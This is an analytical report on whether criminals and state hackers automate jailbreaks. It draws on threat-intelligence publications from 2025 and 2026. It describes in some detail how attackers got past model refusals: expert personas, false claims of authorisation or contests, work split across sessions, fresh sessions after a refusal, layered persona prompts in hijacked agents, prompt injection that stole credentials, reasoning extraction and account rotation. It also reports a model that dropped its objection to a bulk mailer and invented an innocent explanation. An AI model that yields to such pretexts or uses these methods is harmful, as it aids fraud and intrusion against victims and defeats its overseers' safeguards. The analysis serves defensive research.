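Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) reports that Google observed no direct attacks on frontier models during 2025 by the state hacking groups and propaganda operations it tracks. Google does not define a direct attack, but it discusses the finding together with attempts to copy a model, so it probably means attacks on the model as property, or something more technical than a false story. The finding can't mean that none of these groups tried to jailbreak Gemini, because the contest-player and student pretexts date from 2025. The same edition also describes APT31, a Chinese group that posed as a security researcher and had Gemini analyse ways to attack specific American targets.

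Google made a similarly vague claim in May, when it wrote that attackers had not achieved "breakthrough capabilities" against the core security logic of frontier models. The appendix to the May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) is more specific. It sorts the incidents by the categories of MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, and the only method under "LLM Jailbreak" is the expert persona supported by a false story. For example, a group called UNC2814 told Gemini to act as a senior security auditor while it looked for flaws in router software. Google calls this a simple form of prompt injection, but it is a jailbreak in the sense used here, because the attackers were Gemini's users and were not hiding instructions from anyone.

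The May edition also describes APT45, a North Korean group, sending Gemini thousands of repetitive prompts, which asked it to analyse one known software vulnerability after another and to check whether code that exploited them worked. APT45 had automated these requests, but Google does not report that the group reworded a single forbidden request many times, as a jailbreak search would.

Some attackers build a prompt into malware, and these prompts don't change either. PROMPTSPY, an Android spyware program, sends Gemini a description of the victim's screen and receives instructions on where to tap. Its fixed prompt gives the model a harmless role to get past the safety filters, then presents the task as a geometry problem. The jailbreak is written by hand, and the extensive automation comes after it. HONESTCUE, which Google described in February, doesn't need a jailbreak. It prompts Gemini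 for short pieces of code that download and run a file, and Google concedes that the prompt is unlikely to look malicious to anyone who doesn't know what the code is for.

### How attackers got past Claude's refusals

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, gives more detail about refusals. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including espionage, fraud, propaganda, surveillance and weapons design. Anthropic gives most of the groups behind them a number beginning with GTG. The table lists the clearest cases in which Anthropic states how an actor avoided or overcame a refusal.

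| Actor | What the actor wanted | Method |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-30006, Iran | Malware and phishing pages | Split the work into harmless-looking web-development requests |
| GTG-87001, Yemen | Guidance software for rockets and missiles | Hid the purpose and split the work across sessions |
| GTG-14021, China | Advice on suppressing named citizens | Prompted again after a refusal |
| GTG-84005, Turkey | An election-manipulation platform for Malaysia | Negotiated milder wording |
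| GTG-04001, Russian speaker in the Central African Republic | Propaganda naming real people as militants | Switched to claims from anonymous sources |
| Operator of a platform for biologists | Help with research on dangerous viruses | Sent refused requests to another company's model |

A person could do any of these things without special software. Anthropic gives a refusal rate for only one individual actor, the one in the Iranian case. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but did worse when the actor split the work into smaller tasks over later sessions. Splitting a task this way hardly counts as a jailbreak, since each request may be one that Claude ought to answer. The actor had already found a way to avoid asking for anything forbidden, so a better adversarial suffix would not have helped much.

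In the Central African case, Claude would not name real people as militants, an accusation that could have led security forces to act against them, and the actor settled for a vaguer story. The Malaysian platform's builders had more success, because the milder wording let them keep working towards the same capability.

In GTG-14021, three sets of actors with links to the Chinese police and state security used Claude to monitor petitioners and dissidents. One local security bureau wrote its procedure up as a manual, including a prompt that told Claude to play an intelligence analyst serving the state. With such a manual, a whole bureau can use a prompt that one person wrote by hand. A contractor in another Chinese case, GTG-14022, also told Claude to play a government analyst, although Anthropic does not report that Claude had refused beforehand.

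Attackers often did not need a jailbreak because the models did not refuse their requests. In April 2026, a Chinese app studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake dating-app users, who talked to at least 25,000 real users over two weeks. The studio's instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-play service, and Claude stayed in character in nearly all the exchanges that Anthropic sampled. Claude refused Iranian surveillance units' explicit requests for profiles and propaganda, but it helped with many of the software tools they needed to collect the information.

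Anthropic doesn't say whether Claude refused requests in the largest hacking operations or how the attackers persuaded it. The attackers may have used simple pretexts like those that worked on Gemini.

### HexStrike, Strix and PentAGI

Those operations clearly did automate the hacking. HexStrike, an open-source framework that connects a language model to security tools, is the software a researcher was supposedly trying out in APT31's false story. In its May edition, Google Threat Intelligence Group describes a suspected Chinese group using HexStrike against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. The attackers linked it to a memory system that recorded the target's exposed machines, so the agent could choose its next scanning tool based on what it had already learned. They also ran Strix, in which several agents look for vulnerabilities and test whether they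 are real.

PentAGI is another public framework of this kind. Anthropic reports that two attackers used it or similar software, and that several operations ran on public frameworks or versions derived from them. One of the two, GTG-50029, was a French-speaking activist working alone who attacked European political parties, media and think tanks. This person gained internal access to at least 14 of 42 targets and took an estimated 12 to 26 gigabytes of databases. The other, GTG-50020, was a Russian-speaking criminal operation whose agents tested websites for common flaws and exploited them without supervision.

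Attackers' use of these frameworks, none of which searches for jailbreaks, shows that they will download and run other people's automated software when it does something they want. Their low use of jailbreak tools therefore can't be due to a general dislike of public code or an inability to install it.

The operators of GTG-20006, a Russian espionage operation, built agents that checked whether security products had detected their malware. If one had, the agents changed the malware and rebuilt it, and they were meant to continue until no product flagged it. This is an automated search that relies only on the detector's verdict. A group that can build this loop could also build one that rewrites prompts until Claude accepts them. Anthropic does not report that the group did so, and the most likely reason is that the group didn't need to.

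GTG-50020 used prompt injection to steal credentials from the sandbox, or isolated test environment, where an AI company ran automated evaluations. The credentials included working keys to several providers' models. The group then used similar techniques on about thirty AI companies in four days, with small adjustments for each. It was trying to get access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, but failed. Anthropic describes this as one successful attack path that the group repeated, which suggests that the group automated the repetition and perhaps the adjustments. Nothing in the account indicates that a program searched for the wording of the injected instructions.

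### Accounts that attackers can afford to lose

A provider can close an account used for an automated jailbreak search, but attackers have put considerable effort into making such closures matter little. Google Threat Intelligence Group reports that UNC6201, a China-linked group, tried to use a public script that registers premium chatbot accounts and immediately cancels them. The script supposedly handles the checks meant to exclude bots, including text-message verification. Another China-linked group, UNC5673, used relay software that pools many Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts. The traffic then appears to come from many customers, and closing one account barely interrupts it.

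Other attackers use other people's accounts. According to Anthropic, the activist in GTG-50029 worked for a month using only stolen keys and wrote software that switched between them so that the activist's traffic mixed with the owners'. A pro-opposition propagandist in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts. Anthropic banned the operator of the platform for biologists, who returned within days.

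An attacker-model loop that needs 90 queries per request could spread them over 90 of these accounts, so that no single account would show more than one odd question. Google and Anthropic describe attackers using the accounts to avoid bans, regional blocks and bills, but neither describes a criminal or state hacker using them to search for a jailbreak. Spreading the queries would make such a search harder to detect, so the lack of reports is weaker evidence that such searches don't happen than the absence of a thousand variants from a single account would be.

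### Model extraction and the twelve thousand requests

The heaviest automated querying came from companies that wanted to copy a model. In model extraction, or distillation, a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's answers to a great many questions. This is an ordinary training method when the stronger model's owner agrees, but Google and Anthropic forbid it without permission. Both also withhold their models' full reasoning, the working a model does before it answers, because a competitor could learn a lot from it. Google gives users a summary of Gemini's reasoning, and Claude returns a reference in place of the full text.

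Getting a model to reveal that reasoning is therefore a jailbreak, although the output is valuable rather than dangerous.

In its February edition, Google Threat Intelligence Group describes a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to make Gemini write out its full reasoning in the language of the question. Google believes the aim was to reproduce Gemini's abilities in languages other than English. It recognised the campaign in progress and reports that it protected the reasoning. The questions varied widely, but Google quotes a single instruction for extracting the reasoning. If every prompt used that instruction, the campaign automated the use of a jailbreak, not the search for one. In a shorter post, Google (2026) attributes the frequent extraction attempts to private companies around the world and expects other businesses with their own models to face them soon.

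Anthropic reports extraction on a much larger scale. It attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, the Chinese company that makes the Qwen models. At its peak, the campaign sent nearly three million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts, an average of about 850 per account. Each request carried the same added instruction, which made Claude write its reasoning into the visible answer. Anthropic also accuses Moonshot AI, the maker of Kimi, of secretly passing almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days. The requests came through 5,380 accounts, an average of fewer than six per account per day, which few providers would find suspicious. Moonshot also recovered some of the withheld reasoning by replaying material from one session in another. All these figures come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it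 accuses.

In one of these extraction cases, a laboratory that Anthropic does not name tested jailbreaks on Claude by sending more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for getting it to reveal its reasoning. Claude rejected the vast majority. The laboratory then ran a larger campaign using the techniques that had worked.

This experiment closely resembles a run of a red-teaming toolkit, and at that volume a program almost certainly sent the prompts. The laboratory was not testing Claude to publish the results or to help Anthropic, so the experiment counts here as automated jailbreaking outside research. The extent of the automation is unclear because Anthropic does not say whether people or a model wrote the 12,000 variants. It also does not say whether the laboratory used early results to write later variants, as an attacker-model loop would. If it did not, the experiment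 only tested ideas prepared in advance, though on a very large scale.

The laboratory's situation was also unusual. It wanted one technique to reuse on a huge number of questions, so even a low success rate would be worth the effort, and a program could check the results fairly easily. A criminal who wants one phishing message has neither advantage. The case therefore shows that an organisation outside research will automate jailbreak testing when the reward is large enough, but it is weak evidence about ordinary criminals.

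### What providers see and what they publish

Anthropic states that its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel activity it found, so they can't be used to estimate how common any method is. The nine influence operations in its account, for example, don't show that propagandists outnumber fraudsters. But the selection makes the shortage of automated jailbreaks more informative, because a criminal group that ran GCG or an attacker-model loop against Claude would be novel, and Anthropic would have good reason to include it.

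A provider that had caught a working suffix would also have a reason to keep quiet, and might reasonably repair the model without mentioning the string. Anthropic acknowledges that it published only a small sample of the techniques that laboratories used to extract reasoning, and it left the research techniques and institutions out of its biology cases. Secrecy explains the lack of examples better than the lack of any general statement, since nobody could learn how to run the attack from "the attackers used an automated search". Google did name the software that attackers used to open accounts and scan networks.

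Neither company publishes a count of jailbreak attempts by type. A table of a thousand blocked accounts, showing how many used public prompts, personas, split tasks or unreadable strings, would answer most of the question, and the providers probably have much of the data. Google's report of a "handful" of cases in January 2025 is about as close as either comes to a count. The published accounts describe methods that attackers have used, but a method they don't mention could account for a small share of attempts.

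Providers also can't read everything that people send. The platform for biologists sent its users' traffic through a service with zero data retention, which means the provider doesn't keep the content of requests. Anthropic's classifier still blocked the grant application that led to the investigation, but an attack that no classifier stopped would have left much less evidence. GTG-17002, a Chinese researcher who designed software for choosing which air defences to suppress first, ran a private model on an internal network in addition to using Claude. Google Threat Intelligence Group reported in November 2025 that APT28, a Russian state group, had built malware that gets its commands from an open Qwen model through the hosting site Hugging Face. Google's and Anthropic's logs would not cover attacks on models like these.

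## Prompts recovered from attackers' machines and decoy servers

Security companies sometimes collect prompts that attackers leave behind, which preserve wording that Google and Anthropic mostly summarise. Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat research group, examined a collection of these prompts in 2026. Its main finding was that most of the attackers got models to comply without sophisticated techniques or encoding.

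### Logs on the attacker's own computer

Coding assistants such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor log the user's prompts on the computer where they run. Talos gathered attackers' logs and, in some cases, the settings, scripts and stolen data stored beside them. It sorted the activity by purpose: writing malicious software, scaling up criminal operations, and looking for vulnerabilities to report or sell.

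Talos also lists the ways attackers got past refusals. One of the most common was an unsupported claim to own the equipment under attack. Others called the work a capture-the-flag contest or a bug bounty, in which companies pay outsiders to report security flaws. Some split a risky job across several sessions and files, or stored a blanket permission in a file that the model reads in every session. One group replaced aggressive verbs with neutral ones. Talos found no elaborate encoding, a category that would presumably have included adversarial suffixes.

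Talos does not publish how many logs or attackers it studied or how many used each method, so "most" is its analysts' judgement and readers cannot convert it to a percentage. It describes ten cases in some detail, and the table covers the seven that show how an actor avoided or responded to refusals.

| Actor | What Talos recovered | Approach | Resistance from the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builder of a tool for flooding websites with traffic | Prompts | Claimed to be testing the actor's own equipment | Strong, but only after it had delivered the basic tool |
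| Bulk mailer | 5 sessions | Claimed the addresses belonged to former users | Dropped after one claim |
| Russian-speaking fraudster | Saved memories | Stored a permission covering every target | None described |
| Spanish-speaking thief | Agent settings and conversations | Switched to an uncensored model | Strong until the switch |
| Brazilian Portuguese-speaking tester | 64 sessions | Claimed to own the site or server | Inconsistent |
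| Chinese-speaking operator | 2 sessions with over 4,200 tool actions | Called live services contest targets | None described |
| Operators of Hephaestus, a private hacking framework | Agent instructions and playbooks | Split the work among agents and used neutral verbs | Little or none |

The bulk mailer's logs show that some models drop an objection after little argument. The actor was building a system to send real messages to tens of millions of old addresses and record which ones still worked. The model objected that one list contained customers of an unrelated shop who had never signed up with the sender, and it called the plan close to phishing. The actor replied that about 50 million people had once been members of the actor's website. The model then withdrew its objection and made up an innocent explanation for the lists' names, though other files contradicted it.

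Other attackers had more trouble. The Spanish-speaking thief spent a long time trying to get one model to attack applications inside the messaging service Telegram, then moved to an uncensored model, which did the work quickly. In the Brazilian Portuguese speaker's logs, a model would not run an exploit against a live website without written authorisation. In other sessions, a short claim of ownership was enough for password attacks.

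Some people in the sample may have been telling the truth about having permission. One bug hunter's files listed the machines covered by a real private engagement, and Talos judged this person to be legitimate. The Brazilian Portuguese speaker also showed some signs of doing real consultancy work. A model makes no mistake when it accepts a true claim of permission, so the share of actors who met little resistance overstates how often false claims succeed.

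Talos does not discuss who composed the prompts, but the conversations contain clues. The actors answered specific objections, made typing errors and sometimes lost patience, so people almost certainly typed most of their messages. The Russian-speaking fraudster's saved memory has no such clues. It contains instructions to act without ethical refusals and to treat all targets as approved in advance. The fraudster might have written it, copied it or asked a model to draft it, and the file would look the same in each case.

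A coding assistant's logs could also miss an attacker-model loop that ran as a separate program. Talos could have found such a program where it had the attacker's scripts as well as the logs, but it doesn't say how many attackers left both.

The Hacker News' *CyberXero Uses Claude Code in Campaign That Stole Over 628,000 Ukrainian Records* (2026) describes a similar find by the security firm SOCRadar, an open directory containing a Russian-speaking criminal's working files, including logs of AI sessions. The criminal, whom SOCRadar calls CyberXero, breaks into networks to sell access to them. CyberXero ran Claude Code with 51 specialised agents and connected PentAGI, the public hacking framework, to a commercial intrusion tool. One automated run scanned 4,708 targets and confirmed access to the administration panels of 429 websites.

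To get past refusals, CyberXero told the model that it was running an authorised test of its own infrastructure, and started new sessions. A new session hides earlier refusals from the model, as PAIR's fresh conversations do. CyberXero had automated the scanning and much of the break-in, but there is no sign in the account that a program wrote the claim of authorisation.

### Instructions sent to decoy servers

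Some attackers look for model servers that their owners have left open to the internet and run their agents on them. This gives the attackers free computing and leaves no account for a provider to ban. These servers usually keep no memory between requests, so the agent has to send its full instructions every time. If the server is a honeypot, its operator receives the task, the list of tools and any jailbreak.

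Symantec, a security company, caught one such agent in the summer of 2026. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* reports that the agent's orders were to scan the internet for targets, steal databases and passwords, and install cryptocurrency miners on victims' machines. The agent could take up to 100,000 steps without asking a person. The request defined about 74 tools.

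The jailbreak had several layers. One told the model that reading passwords, access keys and database designs was ordinary programming work, which it should never refuse. Another cast the model as a fictional companion devoted to the operator, for whom any refusal would be a betrayal. The operators also banned words the model might use to object. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* mentions a further layer that disguised the model's identity. All of this is readable text, and hand-written jailbreaks also use role-play and false reassurance.

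It is unclear who wrote the prompt. Its summary names only a handful of tools, but the request included 74. The operators may have kept adding tools to an old prompt of their own, or attached somebody else's prompt to their tools. The devoted companion persona has nothing to do with hacking and would suit a role-play chatbot better, which makes it a little more likely that they copied the prompt. Symantec could test this by searching public jailbreak collections for the same passages.

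Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks*, which dates Symantec's report to 21 October, notes that the honeypot did not execute the attacker's tools. The capture therefore shows what the operators wanted the agent to do, but not whether the jailbreak worked on any model. TechRadar's claim that the criminals stole credentials goes beyond this evidence. Most of the more than 127,000 requests the honeypot received were searches for exposed models, attempts to use stolen keys and probes for configuration files, so the total does not measure jailbreaking.

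Zenity Labs' *bring your own agent hijacking exposed ai backends to power offensive operations* describes three operators caught by the security company's decoys in the spring of 2026, one of whom certainly copied most of a prompt. This operator sent 140,000 characters that contained the full standard instructions of the hacking framework Strix, which Zenity could recognise because Strix's code is public. Those instructions include a claim that the agent has full authorisation, so the operator did not need to write one and may not have read it. The operator's own contribution was to name a live target, a French auction site, and to keep telling the agent to retry.

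The second operator replaced the standard instructions of OpenAI's Codex with a persona that used bland technical terms for break-ins and was described as having absolute legal permission. Zenity calls the text tailor-made. It mixes formal English with colloquial Chinese that includes a swear word and a complaint about the task. A person probably typed the Chinese and may have asked a model to draft the English. Zenity estimates that the operator meant to use the persona to reverse-engineer websites, but the operator sent only test greetings with it.

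The third operator sent the 150 tool definitions of the HexStrike framework, and Zenity describes no jailbreak in that request.

Clark (2026), in *LLMjacking evolved*, describes a tool that the cloud security company Sysdig observed for long enough to see its prompts change. The tool used an exposed model server to look for vulnerabilities, write exploits and extract passwords. Its instructions for each stage included a statement that this was an authorised test. It repeated every instruction word for word, in one case well over a hundred times.

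In the first session, which lasted about eight and a half hours, the developer rewrote some stages in place. The instruction for examining websites went through three versions and became much longer. An automated jailbreak search also revises its prompts, but PAIR can write dozens in a few minutes. The developer's revisions also added detail about the task and kept the claim of authorisation. Clark reads them as ordinary software development, and the pace fits a person, possibly with a model's help on the wording.

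The claim of authorisation may have been true. All the targets were on private networks, some in an address range that a hacking training service uses, and Clark does not settle what the developer intended. Using the server without permission was still theft of computing, and Clark says an established black market resells stolen access to models. The tool's first probes had also requested a version of Llama with its refusals removed, which would have made a jailbreak unnecessary.

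In all these captures except HexStrike's, software sends a fixed, readable claim or persona with each request, much as the PROMPTSPY malware does. A provider's log might then contain hundreds of copies of the same jailbreak, and someone who only counted them might conclude that the attacker had used an automated jailbreak tool. Comparing successive requests shows the difference, because an automated search changes the wording after a refusal, while these agents repeat their instructions and change only the material they are working on.

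### A pretext that leaked into the attack

Sysdig has also published evidence about jailbreaks that it did not observe directly. *How attackers are jailbreaking LLMs with CTF framing* (Clark, 2026) describes attacks in early June on five programs, four of them components of language-model systems. In these attacks, the label that identifies the software making a web request typically combined "CTF" (capture the flag), the name of the program under attack and the catalogue number of a known vulnerability. Similar words appeared in passwords, access key names and the name of a cloud session.

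Clark argues that a person would have no reason to label an attack this way, while a coding assistant tends to name things after the words in the request. He concludes that the attackers told their assistants they were working on a contest or looking for known vulnerabilities, then used the code almost unchanged. The repetition across unrelated fields supports his conclusion well.

It is harder to establish that the pretext was a jailbreak. Sysdig saw neither the prompts nor a refusal, so it can't show that the assistants would have declined the same request without the pretext. The evidence is also weaker for four of the ten internet addresses that Clark lists. Six used the contest abbreviation, but these four only had labels describing a vulnerability scan or scanner, which an ordinary security tool might use. Two of the six are so close numerically that they may belong to one operator.

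Clark tracks two of the sources as separate operators, yet they sent the same label to the same target. He considers three explanations: they were working together, they used the same packaged tool, or they independently gave an assistant the same pretext. He prefers the third because other operators used similar labels. But his follow-up found that the two sources shared several more identical labels, including one whose ending describes a quick automatic login. Two assistants might well both mention the contest and the vulnerability number, but they would be unlikely to produce the same ending every time. A shared tool, or one person using two addresses, seems more likely. In that case, much of the evidence that the method had spread could come from one prompt.

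The labels can't show whether the attackers wrote the pretext themselves. An attacker could have obtained the same code by typing the pretext, pasting it from a forum or using a program that added it automatically.

The same post describes a much clearer case of copying. A different attacker sent a company's AI agent a message disguised as an internal security check, to make the agent run a command that would give the attacker control of the machine. The advisory for the vulnerability had demonstrated it with a harmless command and similar audit language. The attacker kept the language and replaced the command. Clark could see this because the advisory was public and the attacker's message had reached a server that Sysdig was watching.

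### The Mexican government breach

Press accounts of a breach in Mexico suggest that getting past a model's refusals took much longer there. Gambit Security, an Israeli startup, described the case in February 2026 and published a technical report in April. *Hacker used Anthropic's Claude AI to steal Mexican government data* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that an unknown user wrote Spanish prompts telling Claude to act as an elite hacker, and stole 150 gigabytes of government data. Anthropic said that the hacker probed Claude continuously until a jailbreak worked, and that Claude still refused some requests afterwards. A later Los Angeles Times article, *How our AI bots are ignoring their programming and giving hackers superpowers*, reports that the attackers used more than 1,000 prompts to bypass the safeguards.

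That number appears to cover the whole operation. Hackread's *Hacker Used Claude Code, GPT-4.1 to Exfiltrate Hundreds of Millions* reports a total of 1,088 prompts, which led to 5,317 commands in 34 sessions. That is about 32 prompts per session and five commands per prompt, which looks like somebody directing an agent. Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions* reports that the jailbreak itself took 40 minutes. At one prompt a minute, it would have needed about 40 prompts, not 1,000. The attackers probably used some more on later refusals, when Claude questioned whether the work was legitimate or asked for evidence of authorisation.

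SlashGear's *How Hackers Used A Popular AI* reports that the attackers first claimed to be working for a bug bounty, and Claude refused. It complied after they dropped the story and gave it a plan of action. The same pretext worked for many of Talos's attackers.

The opening role-play and the false story look like a person's work. The plan could be the attackers' own, an extract from a testing manual or the output of another chatbot, and the press accounts don't show which. The pace makes a fully automated loop less likely, because at PAIR's speed a program that kept trying for 40 minutes would probably have sent hundreds of variants. Gambit timed the jailbreak, so it probably has the times of the individual prompts, and publishing them would help show whether the attack was automated.

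Several Mexican bodies dispute the breach. The tax authority found no sign of one in its access logs, the electoral institute reported no unauthorised access in recent months, and the state of Jalisco denied that anyone had broken into its systems. Their statements are more relevant to what the attackers stole than to what they typed to Claude. Accounts also differ on whether there was one hacker or a small group.

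OpenAI said its models refused the rule-breaking attempts it had identified, but Gambit reports that the attackers used GPT-4.1 to process data from 305 internal servers. The attackers may not have needed a jailbreak for this, because sorting documents looks like office work.

### What the finders could see

Response times can help investigators recognise a program, but not find out who wrote its prompt. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (2024) describes a decoy that tries to identify visitors controlled by a language model. Human testers needed several seconds to read and answer its messages, while most of the bots' responses arrived in under 1.7 seconds. An agent using a fixed jailbreak would answer as fast as one that wrote a new jailbreak each time. To identify the author, investigators need an earlier copy of the text or the conversation in which somebody drafted it, and few attackers leave either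 behind.

The companies behind these finds all sell security products or services, so they benefit when readers think attackers are dangerous and models' built-in safeguards are weak. This may explain some of the language about guardrails achieving almost nothing. Their commercial interest is less likely to have hidden automated jailbreaking, because a security company that found an example would have every reason to publish it, as Anthropic does with its notable cases.

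Careless attackers are over-represented in all this evidence, and probably in Google's. CyberXero left a working directory open to the internet, the operators of Symantec's agent sent their whole prompt to a stranger's server, and the Codex user revealed the name of a personal GitHub account. A group that searched for jailbreaks in private could easily avoid these mistakes.

But careless attackers can still be skilled. CyberXero coordinated 51 agents, and Hephaestus could take an intrusion from reconnaissance to a lasting foothold without a human operator. Like the Russian espionage group that rebuilt its malware automatically, they had the skill to automate jailbreaking, yet their records show fixed claims of permission, new sessions and carefully divided tasks.

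## Crime forums: what is taught and sold

In March 2026, a newcomer to a Russian-language crime forum, called Trim, posted a tutorial on getting Anthropic's Claude Opus to write malware. On 21 June, Trim returned with a product, an automated scanner that looks for weaknesses in websites. *How One Threat Actor Turned Frontier AI Into an Offensive Platform* (Maor, 2026), written for the security company Cato Networks, describes both posts. Maor dates the tutorial to 13 March, while Infosecurity Magazine, reporting the same research, gives 31 March. He also writes that nearly three months passed before the product appeared, which fits 31 March (82 days) better than 13 March (100 days).

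Trim named six methods, and Maor describes three of them. In "Context Warming", the user asks harmless professional questions until the model treats the user as a legitimate auditor, then makes the malicious request. The "Black Box Principle" is an instruction to consider only the structure of a piece of code, not its purpose. In "Ghost Reset", the user responds to a refusal by starting a new conversation, blaming the interruption on the internet connection and asking for a milder version of the same thing.

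All three are hand-written, and anyone can use them in a chat window. The attackers Talos described also claimed respectable roles, and CyberXero opened new sessions after refusals. Trim claimed that Ghost Reset works "in 90% of cases" but gave no count to support this.

If Claude still refused, Trim recommended trying Kimi, GLM-5 or MiniMax 2.5. The last resort was to rent a server for $3 an hour and run a copy of GLM-5 with its refusals removed. Renting the server for a full month would cost about $2,160, but a person who wants one piece of malware could rent it for an afternoon.

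### Which part of Trim's product is automatic

The product, AI Pentest Checker, runs fourteen conventional security tools against a website. One of them, Nuclei, checks the site against more than 3,000 templates, and others look for hidden pages and leaked passwords. Claude Opus 4.8 then works on the most serious findings, and GLM-5 writes up how to exploit them. Trim promised a report on a target in under ten minutes.

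The jailbreak in this arrangement is a system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer sends to a model ahead of the user's messages. Trim described it as a modified version of a prompt leaked from Fable 5, another Anthropic model. Nothing in Maor's account suggests that a program wrote it or rewrites it when Claude refuses. The scanning, analysis and report are automatic, but the same jailbreak text goes out with each request.

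Maor considers the leak very significant because an attacker who knows the exact wording of a model's rules can work around each clause, but this is doubtful here. A developer who reaches a model through an access key supplies the system prompt, so Fable 5's rules would not have applied to Trim's requests. Claude's trained refusals would still have applied, and the leaked text doesn't disclose those. Trim more likely used the leaked text as an example of how official instructions look, or mentioned it to impress buyers.

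The evidence for some of the commercial details is also weaker than the headlines suggest. Maor writes that Trim built the tool on a Claude key bought for $4 from an unofficial reseller, but in summarizing the tutorial he describes Trim telling readers where to buy such keys, which is a slightly different claim. A scanner with regular customers would presumably need a steady supply of keys. Trim offered free access to the first fifty testers and was still looking for partners to make money from the tool, so there is no sign that anyone had paid for it.

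### What forum members discuss

Stevens, in *New Bitsight Research Shows AI Abuse Is Moving Beyond the Jailbreak Prompt*, summarises research by the security company Bitsight covering July 2025 to July 2026. Its analysts found jailbreak activity on forums, in Telegram channels and direct messages, in code repositories and in marketplace conversations. Early on, people mostly copied a shared prompt to see what happened, and much of what they shared didn't work. More recently, they have experimented with disguised wording, sending a request to whichever model is likeliest to accept it ("model routing"), testing on several models and "retry logic".

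Retry logic is the closest thing in this material to an automated jailbreak, but the term could mean two things. A program may send the same prompt repeatedly, which helps because models don't always give the same answer. If a prompt works on one attempt in ten and the attempts are independent, 20 attempts will produce at least one success about 88% of the time. Such a program takes a few lines of code and no knowledge of the research. Alternatively, a program may have a model rewrite the prompt after each refusal, which would be an attacker-model loop. Stevens does not distinguish these two meanings. Multi-model testing is similarly vague, since it could describe either running a red-teaming toolkit or trying prompts by hand in several browser tabs.

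Stevens gives no count of posts, so the claim of a change over time rests on the analysts' judgement. Old material also remains online. One advertisement for a free ChatGPT jailbreak, on a site called DarkForums, had been up since 2023. That year, Shen, Chen and colleagues published a collection of the jailbreaks then circulating online, titled *"Do Anything Now"* after a role-play persona that many users told ChatGPT to adopt. Trim's methods are subtler than that persona, but they are also written by hand.

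The security company Group-IB searched crime forums and Telegram for posts that contained jailbreak prompts or offered them for sale. The quarterly figures in its white paper *Weaponized AI* (2026) add up to 108 posts in 2024 and 106 in the first three quarters of 2025. By comparison, forum members in 2025 started 23,621 threads with an AI term in the title, more than 200 for each jailbreak post, although the two counts do not cover quite the same places or months.

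The company also reports that general interest in AI rose 371% between 2019 and 2025, but nearly all of that rise came in one year. The number of new threads went from 4,592 in 2022 to 24,084 in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and has stayed at about that level since.

A second figure has been misreported. Group-IB's explainer on detecting jailbreaks states that the company tracked 251 jailbreak requests or sales by the end of September 2025, almost twice as many as in all of 2024. The white paper reports that the 2025 posts had almost equalled the 2024 total by then. In the white paper, 251 appears to be the number of jailbreak posts since January 2021 about ChatGPT and OpenAI's other models, out of about 450 for all models, possibly with duplicates. On the white paper's figures, jailbreak posts were appearing perhaps 30% faster in 2025 than in 2024.

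Two other collections are less useful for estimating how common this activity is. BI.ZONE's *Threat Zone 2026* (2026) draws on more than 7,400 posts about AI from forums and Telegram, and lists jailbreaking, uncensored models and tools for automating attacks among the subjects that interested members. ZeroFox's *LLM Jailbreak Chatter on the Deep and Dark Web* (2026) reports that around the release of Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June, a member of Exploit, a well-known Russian-language forum, asked whether anyone had already tested a jailbreak. The question suggests that the member was not using a toolkit such as garak, which would have let them run the test alone.

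### Looking for the research tools by name

Forum members who used the research methods would probably mention them by name, for example when asking for help with installation. Group-IB sorts its jailbreak posts by target model, not by technique, so its figures can't be used to count posts about GCG, PAIR, garak or PyRIT. Accounts of individual products provide partial evidence. Maor names five of the scanning tools in Trim's product, Google names four open-source programs behind a chatbot called Xanthorox, and Group-IB lists more than twenty criminal AI tools and their sellers. None of the four research names appears in these lists.

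This is modest evidence of absence, because a list of products for sale would not include a tool that somebody downloaded free and used privately. A company with a forum archive could get better evidence by searching it for an afternoon. The words "garak" and "PyRIT" are rare enough to give few false matches, but "PAIR" would give too many to be useful, and matches for "GCG" would need checking by hand. Even a correct match could be a link to a news story rather than a sign that somebody used the tool.

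The more serious limit is that forums may underrepresent capable actors. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest* (2026) describes forum posters as mostly unsophisticated and says that more capable actors leave far fewer traces in the open. Its example of a capable actor is the developer of VoidLink, a professional-quality malware framework that Check Point Research exposed in January 2026. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* adds that criminals increasingly run altered models on their own machines, so they have less reason to ask for help or buy access on forums. Both claims serve the security companies' interest in selling private intelligence, but they are plausible.

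### Jailbreaks for sale

Group-IB found step-by-step instructions for getting past the safeguards of any mainstream chatbot on sale for a single payment of $30. "Jailbreak framework services" are more elaborate and consist of reusable templates for several models. Group-IB's example, BRUTUS, was advertised on Exploit as a subscription.

The explainer prices such services at $50 to $200 a month, but in the white paper that range covers a broader row of "unrestricted chatbots", which includes BRUTUS and chatbots that sellers claim to host themselves. Elsewhere the white paper puts subscriptions to those chatbots at $30 to $200. The explainer's range is therefore a fair guide to what a criminal pays for a model that won't refuse, but it is not clearly the price of a jailbreak framework.

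The market also looks small. Group-IB estimates that at least three sellers of unrestricted chatbots have more than 1,000 users between them. At the quoted prices, 1,000 subscribers would bring in $30,000 to $200,000 a month.

Group-IB writes that defenders' fixed rules cannot keep up with a vendor like BRUTUS, which can release a new version of its templates within weeks. Like the slow revisions that Sysdig watched, this pace fits a person editing templates when customers complain better than it fits an attacker-model loop. However, Group-IB doesn't describe how the seller writes the templates, and a seller could run an automated search in private and offer only the results. A buyer would then be like the Italian students who pasted in ready-made strings.

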